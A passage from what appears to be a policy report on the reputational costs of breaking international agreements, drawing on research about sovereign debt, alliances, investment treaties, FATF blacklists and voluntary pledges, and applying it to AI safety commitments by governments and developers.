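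In an IMF working paper, Catão and Mano (2015) found that the premium lenders charge a country after it defaults is larger and lasts longer than earlier research had suggested. To separate the effect of a country's record from other lending risks, such as heavy debt or slow growth, they scored each country's credit history and controlled for those conditions. They estimated that the premium in recent decades was about 4 percentage points when a government returned to the market, falling to about 2 points after five years.

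A default seldom shuts a government out of borrowing altogether. About two-thirds of defaulting governments borrow again from at least some private foreign lenders within a year, well before they have settled with their existing creditors. Lenders can afford this because they charge higher interest to cover the risk. Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch, in *Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo*, calculated that investors in foreign government bonds earned about 7% a year after inflation over two centuries, even counting defaults and wars. That was around 4 percentage points more than American or British government bonds returned.

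It is less clear whether the premium is large enough to deter default. Meyer and colleagues found that governments rarely repudiate their debts entirely, and that in more than 300 restructurings since 1815 the median loss to creditors was below half. Suppose a government owes $100 billion and a default cuts this to $60 billion. If it then pays 3 percentage points more interest on the remaining debt for five years, the premium costs it $9 billion, much less than the $40 billion it saved. Catão and Mano think the larger premium they found explains why governments avoid default. The example suggests that this premium would have to last much longer, or apply to much more borrowing, to deter governments on its own. Fear of a banking crisis or a recession may also deter them.

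### When allies hold a breach against a state

Governments can refuse to ally with an unreliable state or write a more cautious treaty with it. They have plenty of past conduct to judge by. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states kept their alliance commitments about 75% of the time when war tested them.

Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, found that leaders who had broken an alliance commitment were less likely to form new alliances while they remained in office than leaders who had kept theirs. Leaders' records also affected the disputes their countries became involved in. Crescenzi and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, similarly found that a record of keeping agreements raised a state's chance of forming new alliances.

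A simple count seems to contradict both studies. Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, examined 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950. By 2005, 17 of the 18 states that had violated an alliance had joined another, compared with 31 of the 42 that had not violated one. Kimball and Alatassi argue that when a state breaks its word because it lacks the military means or domestic support to keep it, other governments forgive it.

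Their count shows that a breach does not bar a state from alliances for good, but it is weak evidence that a breach does the state no harm. More than half a century is a long time to find at least one ally. The count also does not account for differences in power. Leeds found that major powers were more likely than other states to break their alliance commitments, and their strength makes them attractive allies. A powerful violator may therefore find new partners more easily than a weak state with a perfect record, but still get fewer or worse offers than if it had kept its word.

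Context seems to explain some of the disagreement. LeVeck and Narang (2017) argue in *How International Reputation Matters* that a breach reveals most about a state when few others are breaking their promises. When many alliances fail together in hard times, even reliable states default, so a violation does little to distinguish them from unreliable ones. LeVeck and Narang gave each state an unreliability score that counts a violation more heavily if violations were rare at the time. Malta and Mali each violated one alliance, but Malta scored 81 for its 1987 violation and Mali scored 6 for its 1960 violation.

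The online appendix to their article covers 4,794 observations, each of one state in one year. The number of past violations was only weakly related to a state's chance of gaining an ally, and the relationship faded after controlling for the time since the state's last new alliance. The weighted score predicted new alliances more consistently. Each additional ten points was associated with roughly 5% to 14% lower odds of gaining an ally. After a single violation, a state's chance of a new alliance dropped immediately, then recovered over about 15 years.

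These results are less secure than they look. In a smaller set of 2,217 observations that also accounts for threats from other states, the link disappears when the analysis controls for the time since the last violation. In the same set, a score based on the current leader's own violations also predicted fewer new alliances, so other governments may partly be judging the leader rather than the state, a possibility Brewster raised.

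Partners that accept an unreliable ally can still protect themselves. In *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, Narang and LeVeck (2019) argue that a government with many allies can survive being let down by one, just as an investor with shares in many companies can survive the failure of one. They found that unreliable states were more likely to end up in alliances of three or more members than in alliances of two, and that governments allied one-to-one with an unreliable partner signed more one-to-one alliances as insurance. They also cite research by Michaela Mattes, who found that states with a poor record get treaties with more precise terms, closer military organisation and links to other issues.

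A researcher who counted only whether a violator found allies would miss all of these changes, which are the kind of safeguards that the theory of reputation predicts. For an AI agreement, the equivalent might be a government that stays in the agreement after breaching it but has to accept inspections that others do not.

### Investment after a dispute

Investment treaties let a foreign company take a government to international arbitration, for instance if officials seize its factory without paying. Governments sign them largely to attract investors. In *Contingent Credibility* (2011), Todd Allee and Clint Peinhardt tested what happens when an investor brings a case under such a treaty, by comparing foreign investment flows with the record of disputes at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), an arbitration body linked to the World Bank.

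"Contingent Credibility" (Allee and Peinhardt, 2011) found that bilateral investment treaties brought in more investment, but only for countries that no investor later took to ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration body for investment disputes. Countries that faced a case lost investment, and they lost more if the tribunal ruled against them. That larger loss suggests that investors pay attention to whether a breach has been established. A company can file a weak claim against an honest government, and if investors reacted only to bad publicity, a government that won its case might suffer nearly as much as one that lost.

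The main weakness of this evidence is that an economic crisis can cause both the dispute and the fall in investment. After its 2001 financial collapse, Argentina devalued its currency and froze the prices that foreign-owned utilities could charge, and investors filed dozens of claims. Many companies would have stayed away from a collapsing economy even if Argentina had broken no treaty. Statistical controls for growth and inflation reduce this problem, but they cannot capture everything an investor on the spot knows. A tribunal is also more likely to rule against a government that has treated investors very badly, and other investors might react to that treatment regardless of the ruling.

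### The case against reputation

Some scholars doubt that leaders pay much attention to past conduct. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer studied crises between the European powers before the First World War. He drew on psychology to argue that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to someone's character and behaviour they like to circumstances. If a rival stands firm, leaders conclude that it is resolute. If it backs down, which is what they wanted, they conclude that it had no choice and expect it to be just as firm next time. On this view, a government gains little by fighting only to protect its reputation.

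Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), looked at how leaders judged their opponents' threats in several crises, including those before the Second World War and the Cold War confrontations over Berlin and Cuba. He found that they mostly considered whether the other side had the military power to carry out a threat and enough at stake to want to, and gave little weight to whether it had carried out earlier threats. Kimball and Alatassi mention an earlier statistical study by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, which also found no effect of past behaviour in 54 cases where one state tried to deter an attack on another.

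Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that the sceptics had looked for the effects of reputation too late, after a crisis had begun. Rivals seldom challenge a government known for standing firm. When they do, they usually have some special reason to think it will give way this time, such as its weak interest in the territory at issue. They have already considered its record before the crisis, so during the crisis they discuss what is new, such as troop movements. A historian reading the minutes of their meetings would therefore find little about reputation, even if reputation had prevented other crises. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo instead looked at which countries faced military challenges, and found that countries that had backed down in earlier disputes faced more of them.

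This is the same selection problem that can exaggerate a treaty's effect in the Article VIII data, but here it hides an effect of reputation. The problem also explains why Gibler turned from crises to alliances, where a government's promise is in writing and others can compare it with what the government did.

The reply weakens the sceptics' case but does not refute it. A country may have backed down because it was weak, and rivals may challenge it again for the same reason. Controls for military strength help, but they do not measure a government's resolve or its army's morale.

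The dispute is about resolve, and only part of it applies to compliance. Press's argument applies best where a partner can see the other side's interests for itself. A government choosing an ally may care more about whether that ally would want to fight the likely enemy than about an old breach. Similarly, Washington might judge a Chinese promise on military AI mainly by what China would gain from breaking it. The argument is weaker for lenders, who cannot easily tell how willing a government will be to repay them in ten years and must rely mostly on its record.

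Mercer's psychological theory may even support the idea of a reputation for compliance. A breach is almost by definition unwelcome to the party that relied on the promise, so that party is likely to blame it on the offender's character. It is likely to give less credit for a kept promise, because it welcomes the result and may put it down to circumstances. If so, a breach would seriously damage the offender's reputation with those it injured, but might hardly change the opinion of bystanders who did not mind it.

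### When a penalty appears

The evidence that states are penalized for breaking agreements is strongest where the breach is clear, an identifiable party loses by it, and others who deal with the state can change their terms. When a government misses a bond payment, the breach has a date, the bondholders who lose are identifiable, and any lender can ask for more interest the next day. Investment disputes nearly meet the same conditions, because a tribunal establishes the breach, a named company has lost money, and other companies can build their factories elsewhere. These are also the two fields in which researchers have found that offenders lose investment or pay more to borrow.

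Alliances meet the conditions less reliably. A state left to fight alone knows who deserted it, but the deserter can often claim that the treaty did not cover that war. Other governments may also need a powerful violator too much to refuse to ally with it. The penalty therefore mainly affects the kind of alliance a violator can get, and it fades within a couple of decades.

Article VIII is precise and the IMF publishes the evidence, but the harm from a violation is spread over thousands of importers and creditors, most of whom lose only a little. Traders and investors could take their business elsewhere, but the research on Article VIII only infers their response from the behaviour of governments that may have feared it. A clear rule and a public record may not be enough to get violations punished if nobody has much reason to act on them.

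Four fields are a small sample, and they differ in other ways. Money is easier to measure than trust between allies, so part of the contrast may reflect better data. The conditions also concern penalties within one field. They don't cover whether a state that defaults on its debts also becomes a less welcome ally, or what companies lose when they break agreements.

The channel between the United States and China for AI incidents comes closer to these conditions than most AI promises governments have made. If one government concealed a serious incident and the other found out, the injured party would be obvious and could respond in kind. Summit declarations meet the conditions less well. If one of the countries at Bletchley did nothing to build the shared understanding of AI risks they promised, the others would all be slightly worse informed, but none would have a particular loss to complain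 about.

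## Does breaking a promise in one field cost a state standing in another?

A government that defaults pays more for its next loan, and one that deserts an ally may struggle to find another. In both cases the penalty comes in the field where the government broke its word. Since expelling a country from an AI safety agreement can defeat the agreement's purpose, the penalty may have to come from another field, such as trade. Partners would impose such a penalty for reputational reasons only if a breach in one field changed how they expected the country to behave in other fields.

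*Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones, 2002) argues that breaking a promise in one field usually does not damage a state's reputation in others. If it did, states should keep all their treaties about equally well, but many keep some far better than others. When Downs and Jones wrote, the United States was behind on its United Nations dues but had paid its NATO bills. Officials at each organisation knew about both records and planned around the one that affected them.

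### Why a state may have several reputations

Someone who believes a state has a single reputation might say that compliance reflects national character. But character should then produce similar conduct in every field, just as an honest person tends to be honest with everyone. A government might instead strategically choose to be more reliable in some fields than in others. Downs and Jones reply that other governments would notice the difference and judge each field separately, giving the state several reputations whether it wanted them or not.

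Their own explanation starts from the fact that a promise can become harder or easier to keep over time. A mild recession may make it harder for a government to repay its loans while hardly affecting its agreement on pesticides. A breach is therefore evidence about whether a state will keep another agreement only if similar events make both agreements hard to keep and the state values the other agreement no more than the one it broke.

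Breaking a treaty can be stronger evidence that a state will break others if the broken treaty was valuable to it. Suppose a state belongs to a fishing treaty worth 3 to it each year and a trade treaty worth 10, and that economic shocks make both equally burdensome to keep. Each year the burden is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12, and the state breaks a treaty whenever the burden is greater than the treaty's value. It will break the fishing treaty in 75% of years and the trade treaty in 17%. If it has broken the trade treaty, the burden must be above 10, so it is certain to break the fishing treaty as well. If it has broken the fishing treaty, the chance that it will also break the trade treaty that year is 22%, only slightly above the 17% its trading partners already expected.

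Downs and Jones apply this to an incident in Haiti, where a small number of security forces turned away American troops trying to land on a UN mission. An American policymaker reportedly called it a blow to the country's credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that anyone then called Germany to confirm that the United States would still defend it, because no German official would have thought the United States valued the two commitments equally. They also point out that the NATO allies quarrelled over banana sales while standing together against Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia. Americans complained that Europeans were protectionist, but this had little effect on the war.

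Newcomers are an exception to the theory. Downs and Jones imagine hiring a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer but cannot build a simple website. If he has done other jobs well for years, you conclude only that he overrates his programming, but if he has just moved to the neighbourhood, you might decide that he is untrustworthy and not let him look after your house either. New states, and states whose form of government has just changed, can be judged in the same broad way until they build up a record in each field.

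Reputation therefore protects strong states more than weak ones. A government that breaks its word to its most valued partner gives all its other partners reason to worry, but if it breaks its word to a small country, only countries it values equally little have reason to worry. Downs and Jones (2004), in *Reputation, compliance and development*, add that developing states generally have poorer compliance records than rich ones, so reputation hurts them more often than it helps them.

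When an agreement provides something that all its members share, such as a stable climate, a state cannot break its promise to only one partner. The relevant factor is then how much the state values the whole agreement. Downs and Jones expect breaches of trade and security agreements to affect a state's reputation most widely, because the recessions and wars that strain these agreements also make many other promises harder to keep. They expect environmental and human rights breaches to have narrower effects, although they admit that little is known about which promises become harder or easier to keep at the same time.

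Downs and Jones's evidence is mostly that they found virtually no examples in earlier research of a breach in one field endangering a state's reputation in every other. This counts against the idea that a state has a single reputation, but a breach could still damage its reputation in one or two related fields. Their theory also assumes that governments track how reliable each partner is under each treaty, how much it values that treaty and what might tempt it to break it. Downs and Jones concede that governments may not make such fine distinctions. Busy officials might rely on a general impression instead.

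### Guzman's reply

Goldsmith and Posner cited the idea that a state has several reputations as a reason to doubt that reputation does much for international law. Guzman answers that having several reputations makes reputation's effect stronger in some fields and weaker in others. He imagines a United States that wants many future trade deals but few environmental ones. If only its conduct in trade affects its reputation in trade, each trade violation does more damage, because good behaviour elsewhere cannot make up for it. But it has less reason to keep its environmental promises, since breaking them would not endanger the trade deals it wants.

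Guzman also considers complete separation between fields implausible, so he expects some information to carry over, but he does not estimate how much. He leaves open whether the boundaries follow subjects, governments or particular pairs of countries.

The two positions are closer than they seem. If a country breaks an environmental treaty because its deadlocked legislature cannot pass the necessary law, the same deadlock could stop it from carrying out a trade deal, so its trading partners should take notice. Downs and Jones would agree, because the same problem threatens both promises. How far the damage to a state's reputation carries over to other fields depends on why it broke its promise, and outsiders often have to guess the reason.

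### Three ways a breach can carry over

A state can also lose standing elsewhere for reasons that have little to do with its reliability. Suppose a government secretly continues a weapons programme it had promised to end. A foreign bank might conclude that the government breaks promises in general and charge it more for a loan (inference). But a neighbouring country might buy missile defences because it thinks the government is preparing an attack (threat perception). A trading partner might ban the government's exports to apply pressure until inspectors can return, while still trusting it to honour trade agreements (linkage).

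Downs and Jones suggest that where governments cut cooperation shows whether they doubt a state's reliability (inference) or want to coerce it (linkage). Governments that doubt a state cut cooperation where its next breach would hurt them most, while those that want to coerce it cut cooperation where the loss would hurt the state most. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry to the World Trade Organization because of its human rights record, but did not threaten to keep it out of environmental or arms agreements. Most other states made no threat. Downs and Jones take this selectiveness as a sign that Washington was using pressure and had not lost faith in Chinese promises generally.

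### What observers infer from conduct in another field

In August 1981, Ronald Reagan dismissed 11,345 striking air traffic controllers. The dispute was domestic, but his national security adviser, Richard Allen, called the dismissals Reagan's first foreign policy decision, and Soviet officials were reportedly impressed. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, tested whether people draw conclusions about foreign policy from a leader's domestic actions.

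The researchers recruited 1,878 people online and told them about Arcadia, an invented country in a dispute with the United States over a sea route. Each person read about five possible Arcadian leaders, whose past choices the researchers varied at random, and judged how likely each was to send in the navy if the Americans imposed a blockade. The table gives the effect of each choice, compared with backing down or taking the milder course.

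| What the leader had done | Increase in the chance that people expected the leader to use force |
|---|---|
| Fought in an earlier international crisis | 26 percentage points |
| Violently repressed protests | 24 points |
| Taken power by violently overthrowing a predecessor | 11 points |
| Refused to compromise over health care reform | 7 points |
| Gone ahead with a controversial speech | About 2 points |

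The effect of repressing protests was statistically indistinguishable from that of fighting in an earlier crisis. In a supplementary experiment, however, no domestic choice was as informative as an international crisis.

Goldfien and colleagues explain the pattern by how much the domestic choice resembles war and how much it matters to the leader. Repression and war both involve deaths, so a leader who accepts one may accept the other. A leader whose hold on power is at stake is also less likely to be performing for foreigners. Their emphasis on similar consequences fits Downs and Jones's theory well, since in both accounts conduct in one field helps predict conduct in another only if the leader faces similar tests in both.

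The experiment measured resolve, and a leader who represses protests has not necessarily broken a promise to anyone abroad. The respondents also knew only a few facts about a stranger. A foreign ministry that has dealt with a government for decades knows much more and should draw narrower conclusions. The results show that people can carry a judgment from one field to another, but they probably overstate how much governments that know each other well do so.

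In a later article, summarised in Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue that domestic policies are often more useful than arms reductions for building trust between rivals, because they can reveal a state's intentions without leaving it open to exploitation.

### When a breach looks like a threat

Andrew Blandford, in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, calls violations of security law "security threat focal points". In game theory, a focal point is a solution that people settle on without discussing it, as when two friends who have lost each other in a station both go to the main clock. Similarly, governments that fear the same rival might each be willing to resist it if the others did too, but they may disagree about which of its actions went too far. A treaty sets a limit that everyone, including the rival, accepted in advance.

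On this argument, a state that builds more missiles than a treaty allows adds to its arsenal and also shows that its earlier promise of restraint no longer holds. The breach gives its opponents an obvious moment to act together. They may arm or form alliances against it, and they may also refuse informal help, such as votes at the United Nations, the use of military bases or voluntary economic measures. A security breach can therefore affect a state's dealings in fields the treaty does not cover.

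Blandford's evidence is historical. He argues, for example, that Soviet violations of the Allies' wartime agreements helped the United States build a favourable system of alliances at the start of the Cold War. But Western governments could also see the Soviet army in Eastern Europe, and might have formed the same alliances even if Moscow had made no promises. Blandford accepts that arming or using force is alarming in itself, but argues that illegality makes it more so. A better test would compare similar military moves that did and did not break a treaty.

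The argument also depends on governments still believing the rule is a good guide to danger. Blandford notes that they find it harder to act together once they stop believing this, as with the Treaty of Versailles before the Second World War. Threat perception may affect many fields, but only a narrow group of broken promises, mainly those about weapons and war, is likely to cause it.

### Linkage by list: the Financial Action Task Force

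The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the clearest case of an institution tying conduct in one field to benefits in another. It sets standards for stopping money laundering and terrorist financing. As the political scientist Julia Morse explained in a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the United States made money laundering a crime in the 1980s. Unless other countries did the same, American banks would be at a disadvantage and criminals could move their money abroad. The United States therefore worked with the other G7 countries and several European states to create FATF.

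FATF has 39 members, no standing charter and no power to make binding law. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that have agreed to follow its standards, although they had little say in writing them. Assessors from member states visit each country, rate its laws from fully compliant to non-compliant, and judge how well it enforces them. A country with too many failing ratings becomes eligible for public listing, and FATF lists it if it doesn't improve enough in the time it is given.

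FATF began publishing its current lists in February 2010. Most of the countries it names are on what outsiders call the grey list. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) describes these countries as working with FATF and committed to fixing the problems it identified within agreed timeframes. They face no formal restriction on their payments. Countries that have not cooperated go on a harsher list, often called the blacklist. According to Morse, FATF had asked its members to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

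Banks may respond anyway, because they answer to their own regulators. National laws based on FATF's standards require them to verify customers' identities and examine riskier customers more closely. Banks must work out for themselves which customers are riskier, and a customer's country is easy to enter into a risk model. Morse puts the fines for such failures at close to $2 billion in 2021. In a separate case, regulators fined Standard Chartered $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions breaches.

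To protect itself, a bank may delay payments from a grey-listed country, charge more for them or close its accounts with banks there. It may do so whether or not it wants to punish the country's government, so the pressure does not depend on any government volunteering to retaliate. The case does not quite fit Downs and Jones's distinction between coercion and self-protection, because FATF's members designed the rules to put pressure on governments, but the banks that apply the pressure are protecting themselves.

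The country's own bankers, who usually oppose more regulation, then press the government for it. Morse found that the Philippines suffered little when FATF first put it on the grey list. Lending from foreign banks dropped sharply only when FATF threatened to move the country to a harsher list. Sending money home also became more expensive for Filipinos working abroad, and the companies that handle these transfers lobbied for new laws.

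### Did the lists change laws and payments?

In 2001, fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to finance terrorism. Many more did so after the attacks of 11 September that year, but their laws had large gaps. Morse counts about 20 countries with strong laws in 2009 and more than 100 some six years later. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, concludes that blacklisting significantly increased the number of states with such laws. Some governments would have acted without the lists, so the whole rise from 20 to more than 100 cannot be attributed to them.

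Morse's claim that the lists work by driving money away is less certain. Her estimate that listing reduces cross-border bank liabilities by about 14% comes from 656 quarterly observations of ten countries, the only ones with complete data on the economic conditions she controlled for. In a sample of 2,680 observations without those controls, the estimated fall is under 3% and could easily be due to chance. Banks also consult many other lists and can buy detailed reports on individual customers, so a country's grey-listing may add little to what they already know.

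The newest evidence supports Morse. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) compared flows of money in the quarters around a listing with the flows predicted from a wide range of economic conditions. They found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, which is $650 million to $1.3 billion for a country that produces $50 billion a quarter. They also looked for a sudden change on the date FATF published its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Outflows changed less. Only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned once a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have closed.

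Lagarda and Verastegui also review earlier research, much of which found little or no effect. This may be because it often relied on annual figures, which can hide a sudden change. It may also be because banks often expect a listing and pull back early, so comparing flows just before and after it misses part of the damage. Lagarda and Verastegui cite monthly payment data in which grey-listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments but sent about as many as before. The results still vary with the countries included, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

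A finance minister who expects a listing to drive out foreign banks has a reason to change the law, even if few of them would really leave. But a government that acts out of fear of the list may do only what is needed to get off it. Lagarda and Verastegui cite an argument that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, and their own results do not show that listing reduces money laundering. FATF's current round of assessments, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on whether controls work in practice.

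### What this predicts for AI

Breaking an AI promise is unlikely to do much automatic damage to a government's standing elsewhere. The strongest temptation to skip a safety test comes from competition between developers, which has little to do with whether the same government will respect a fishing treaty or repay its debts. Partners have better reason to reconsider agreements that the same competition threatens, such as those on military technology or cyber operations. Because AI agreements are new, a state's reputation in other fields may also affect how much others trust its AI promises. Washington and Beijing, for example, each know little about how the other keeps AI promises, but they have decades of experience with each other in trade and arms control.

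Breaking a promise about weapons could damage a state's standing more widely by making other governments see it as a threat. Evidence that a state had let an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear missiles would frighten even governments that had never signed an agreement with it, while a missed deadline for a safety report would not.

Breaking most other AI promises is more likely to affect trade or investment if an institution issues a judgment that others can act on. FATF's experience suggests that the judgment should come from a recognised assessor, name countries and reach companies that have their own reasons to respond. For AI, those companies might be chip sellers, cloud providers or insurers, if their regulators penalised them for ignoring a poor rating.

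Even then, the pressure would be uneven. Downs and Jones expect linkage to work less well against larger and more powerful states, and Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows fell mainly in emerging and developing economies. An AI list modelled on FATF's would probably put the most pressure on countries that buy advanced chips and models from abroad, and the least on the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based.

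## Do vague or voluntary pledges put any reputation at stake?

A promise can have consequences without being law. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) cannot make binding law, yet governments have passed new criminal laws to stay off its lists. However, FATF's standards are detailed enough for assessors to grade a country against them, while many AI promises lack both legal force and such detail. Loose wording may do more than the lack of legal force to protect a government or company that breaks its word, although critics usually complain about the latter.

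### Legal force and precision

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal describe international commitments by three properties. Obligation is how far a commitment legally binds the parties. Precision is how exactly it defines what they must do, which affects how easily an outsider can judge whether they did it. Delegation is how much authority they give a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply the commitment. Hard law is strong in all three. Abbott and Snidal call a commitment soft if it is weak in any, although many writers use "soft law" only for commitments that are not legally binding.

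A commitment can have legal force without precision, or precision without legal force.

| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | IMF Article VIII: do not restrict payments abroad for current transactions | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article VI: pursue disarmament negotiations "in good faith" |
| Not legally binding | American climate target of 2015: emissions 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025 | Bletchley Declaration: build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks |

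Countries without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the nuclear powers ignore Article VI. The nuclear powers reply that they are willing to negotiate when conditions allow. The article contains no date or number that could settle the argument, so a breach is hard to show even though the article is legally binding. By contrast, anyone with the national emissions figures can work out whether the United States met the target it set in 2015.

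Delegating interpretation to courts can make up for vague wording. The Sherman Act of 1890, the oldest American competition law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Judges have spent more than a century deciding what those words cover, so a company can now get fairly exact advice about them. Voluntary AI pledges have no judge to interpret them, so their meaning stays as uncertain as it was when they were signed.

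*The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998), edited by David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff, found that non-binding promises did more than binding ones to influence how countries around the North Sea dealt with marine pollution. The binding conventions had contained few specific duties. In 1987, ministers issued a declaration without legal force that promised to roughly halve the nutrients and several toxic substances entering the sea between 1985 and 1995. Most countries met the target for phosphorus and missed the one for nitrogen, and everyone could see both results. Ministers may have accepted such a demanding target because it was not law. However, governments might have acted even without the declaration, because mass deaths of seals and a large bloom of toxic algae alarmed the public in 1988.

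### What legal form adds

Charles Lipson argues in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) that governments sign treaties partly to stake their reputation publicly. They choose informal agreements when they want speed or secrecy, expect to change the terms, or want to avoid a vote in the legislature.

An informal promise can put a great deal of reputation at stake with a very small audience. At the end of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, provided Moscow kept the arrangement secret. The United States removed them the following spring. Washington's reputation with Soviet leaders depended on keeping the promise, but its reputation with most NATO allies did not, because they knew nothing about it.

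*Compliance and Contestation* (Morse and Pratt, 2019) cites Guzman's view that a legal agreement lets a state make a "maximal pledge of reputation". On that view, a government that makes a non-binding promise still pledges some reputation, but less than it would in a legal agreement.

Guzman and Timothy Meyer explain in *International Soft Law* (2010) why governments might choose the smaller pledge. When a state loses its reputation, nobody receives what it lost, whereas a company that breaks a contract pays damages to the injured party.

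Suppose an offender loses 10 units of reputation for breaching a treaty and 4 for breaching an informal pledge. A government that would gain 7 from a breach would keep the treaty but break the informal pledge. If it would gain 15, it would break either, and under the treaty it would lose an extra 6 that benefits no one. Governments that expect mostly very large gains from a breach may therefore do better with an informal pledge. Guzman and Meyer also argue that non-binding rules are easier to change when governments are unsure what they will want later.

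Both arguments could explain why so many AI promises are voluntary without assuming that anyone made them in bad faith. They explain vague wording less well, because a government that wants a small reputational stake can make a precise promise without legal force, as the North Sea ministers did.

### What an apparent breach reveals

In the earlier example, one clear breach lowered an audience's belief that a developer was reliable from 60% to 13%. Vague wording would have prevented much of that loss.

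When a pledge is vague, the audience sees only apparent breaches. Reliable developers appear to break their word more often, say 20% of the time instead of 5%, because critics may read a pledge more strictly than the developer meant it. Opportunists appear to break theirs less often, say 40% of the time instead of 50%, because some of their real breaches fit a generous reading. If 60 of 100 developers are reliable and 40 are opportunists, 12 reliable developers and 16 opportunists appear to break the pledge. An apparent breach therefore lowers the audience's belief that a developer is reliable only from 60% to 43% (12 of 28).

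The table compares the results. The developer's next promise is a clear one, and as before, a partner gains 1 if the developer keeps it and loses 2 if the developer breaks it.

| What the audience has seen | Belief that the developer is reliable | Chance it keeps its next promise | Average value of a deal to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear promise kept | 74% | 83% | +0.50 |
| Vague pledge, no apparent breach | 67% | 80% | +0.40 |
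| Nothing yet | 60% | 77% | +0.31 |
| Vague pledge, apparent breach | 43% | 69% | +0.08 |
| Clear promise broken | 13% | 56% | −0.32 |

One apparent breach of a vague pledge hurts the developer's reputation somewhat but may not lose it any business, because the partner still expects to gain slightly from another deal. The partner would refuse or ask for safeguards only after a second apparent breach, which lowers the partner's belief in the developer to 27%.

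Vague wording also hurts developers that intend to keep their promises, because they earn less credit for keeping them. An audience might reasonably wonder why a developer made a vague promise when it could have made a precise one. In a young field, though, the reason may be that nobody yet knows what to promise. If a company had been asked in 2023 to name the exact test that would show a model to be dangerous, it could truthfully have said that no such test existed.

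Legal force affects this calculation indirectly, by changing what the audience expects of a reliable developer. If people think that even reliable companies treat voluntary pledges as aspirations and often break them, they learn much less about a company from a clear breach. So a precise voluntary promise puts a reputation at serious risk only if the audience believes that honest companies keep such promises. Companies and officials weaken that belief when they describe a pledge as a mere first step or a set of goals.

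### How the accused defend themselves

Whether an audience accepts that a breach happened also depends on how the accused government responds. Morse and Pratt divide this process into two stages. First, observers decide who was responsible, and the government can claim that the accusation is false or unfair, or that the violation was an accident. Then they decide whether the violation is likely to happen again, and the government can either play it down or apologise and promise to do better.

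In December 2001, Sweden sent two asylum seekers to Egypt, where they were repeatedly tortured. The UN Human Rights Committee found that Sweden had violated its obligations. Swedish officials largely accepted the findings, but said that they had sought assurances from Egypt and been misled. Kyrgyzstan, which had sent asylum seekers back to Uzbekistan, cited a competing promise, saying that its membership of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body, had obliged it to hand the men over.

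Other governments attack the monitor. When the World Anti-Doping Agency accused Russia in 2015 of running a doping programme for its athletes, Russian officials called the charges "baseless" and said that the agency's chairman was acting for Western states. After Ecuador appeared on a blacklist for weak controls on money laundering, its foreign minister said that the monitoring body, to which Ecuador did not belong, had no right to "dictate policy", but he did not dispute the facts.

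Morse and Pratt expect governments that benefit from an agreement to avoid attacking its monitor's credibility, because a discredited monitor would be less useful to them later. They also expect governments to apologise mainly when voters at home are angry about the violation. Their case studies of Sweden and Israel illustrate the theory well but are too few to test it.

Loose wording makes each of these defences easier. A government can admit what it did and still say that it never promised otherwise. Documents may later disprove a denial of the facts, but they are unlikely to prove what the parties meant by a word such as "robust". Promises to "aim" or "work towards" something especially strengthen the accident defence, because a government that tried and failed has kept its promise. Morse and Pratt took the first half of their theory from research on how companies handle scandals, so AI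 developers should be familiar with the same tactics.

### Does shaming work without legal force?

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a treaty, but the emissions targets that governments set under it are not legally binding. If a government misses its target, other countries can do little besides criticise it. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*, tested whether such criticism changes public opinion. They ran survey experiments on national samples of Americans, and only some respondents, chosen at random, read that foreign countries had condemned a government's conduct.

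Foreign criticism made respondents more supportive of compliance, so a government's reputation with its own voters can be at stake even when no court can act against it. The effect was strongest when the government had partly complied. It was weaker when the government had fully complied or had done nothing, in the latter case perhaps because people already disapproved of it. Governments that had partly complied could weaken the effect by answering their critics. Democrats were far more receptive to the criticism than Republicans.

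These results concern a pledge with a number in it. A government with a vaguer pledge could more easily answer its critics, since it could nearly always describe something it had done as partial compliance. The experiments surveyed people shortly after they read about the criticism, so the results do not show whether anyone would vote differently months later or whether other governments would offer worse deals.

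### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

Research on companies gives more reason for doubt. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared that the public would blame the whole industry and that Congress would pass strict laws. Their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of principles and management codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention, and made it a condition of membership. In its early years, the programme had no compulsory outside audits or explicit penalties for members that fell short.

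Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies, using the toxic releases that plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. Well-known companies and companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to belong. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

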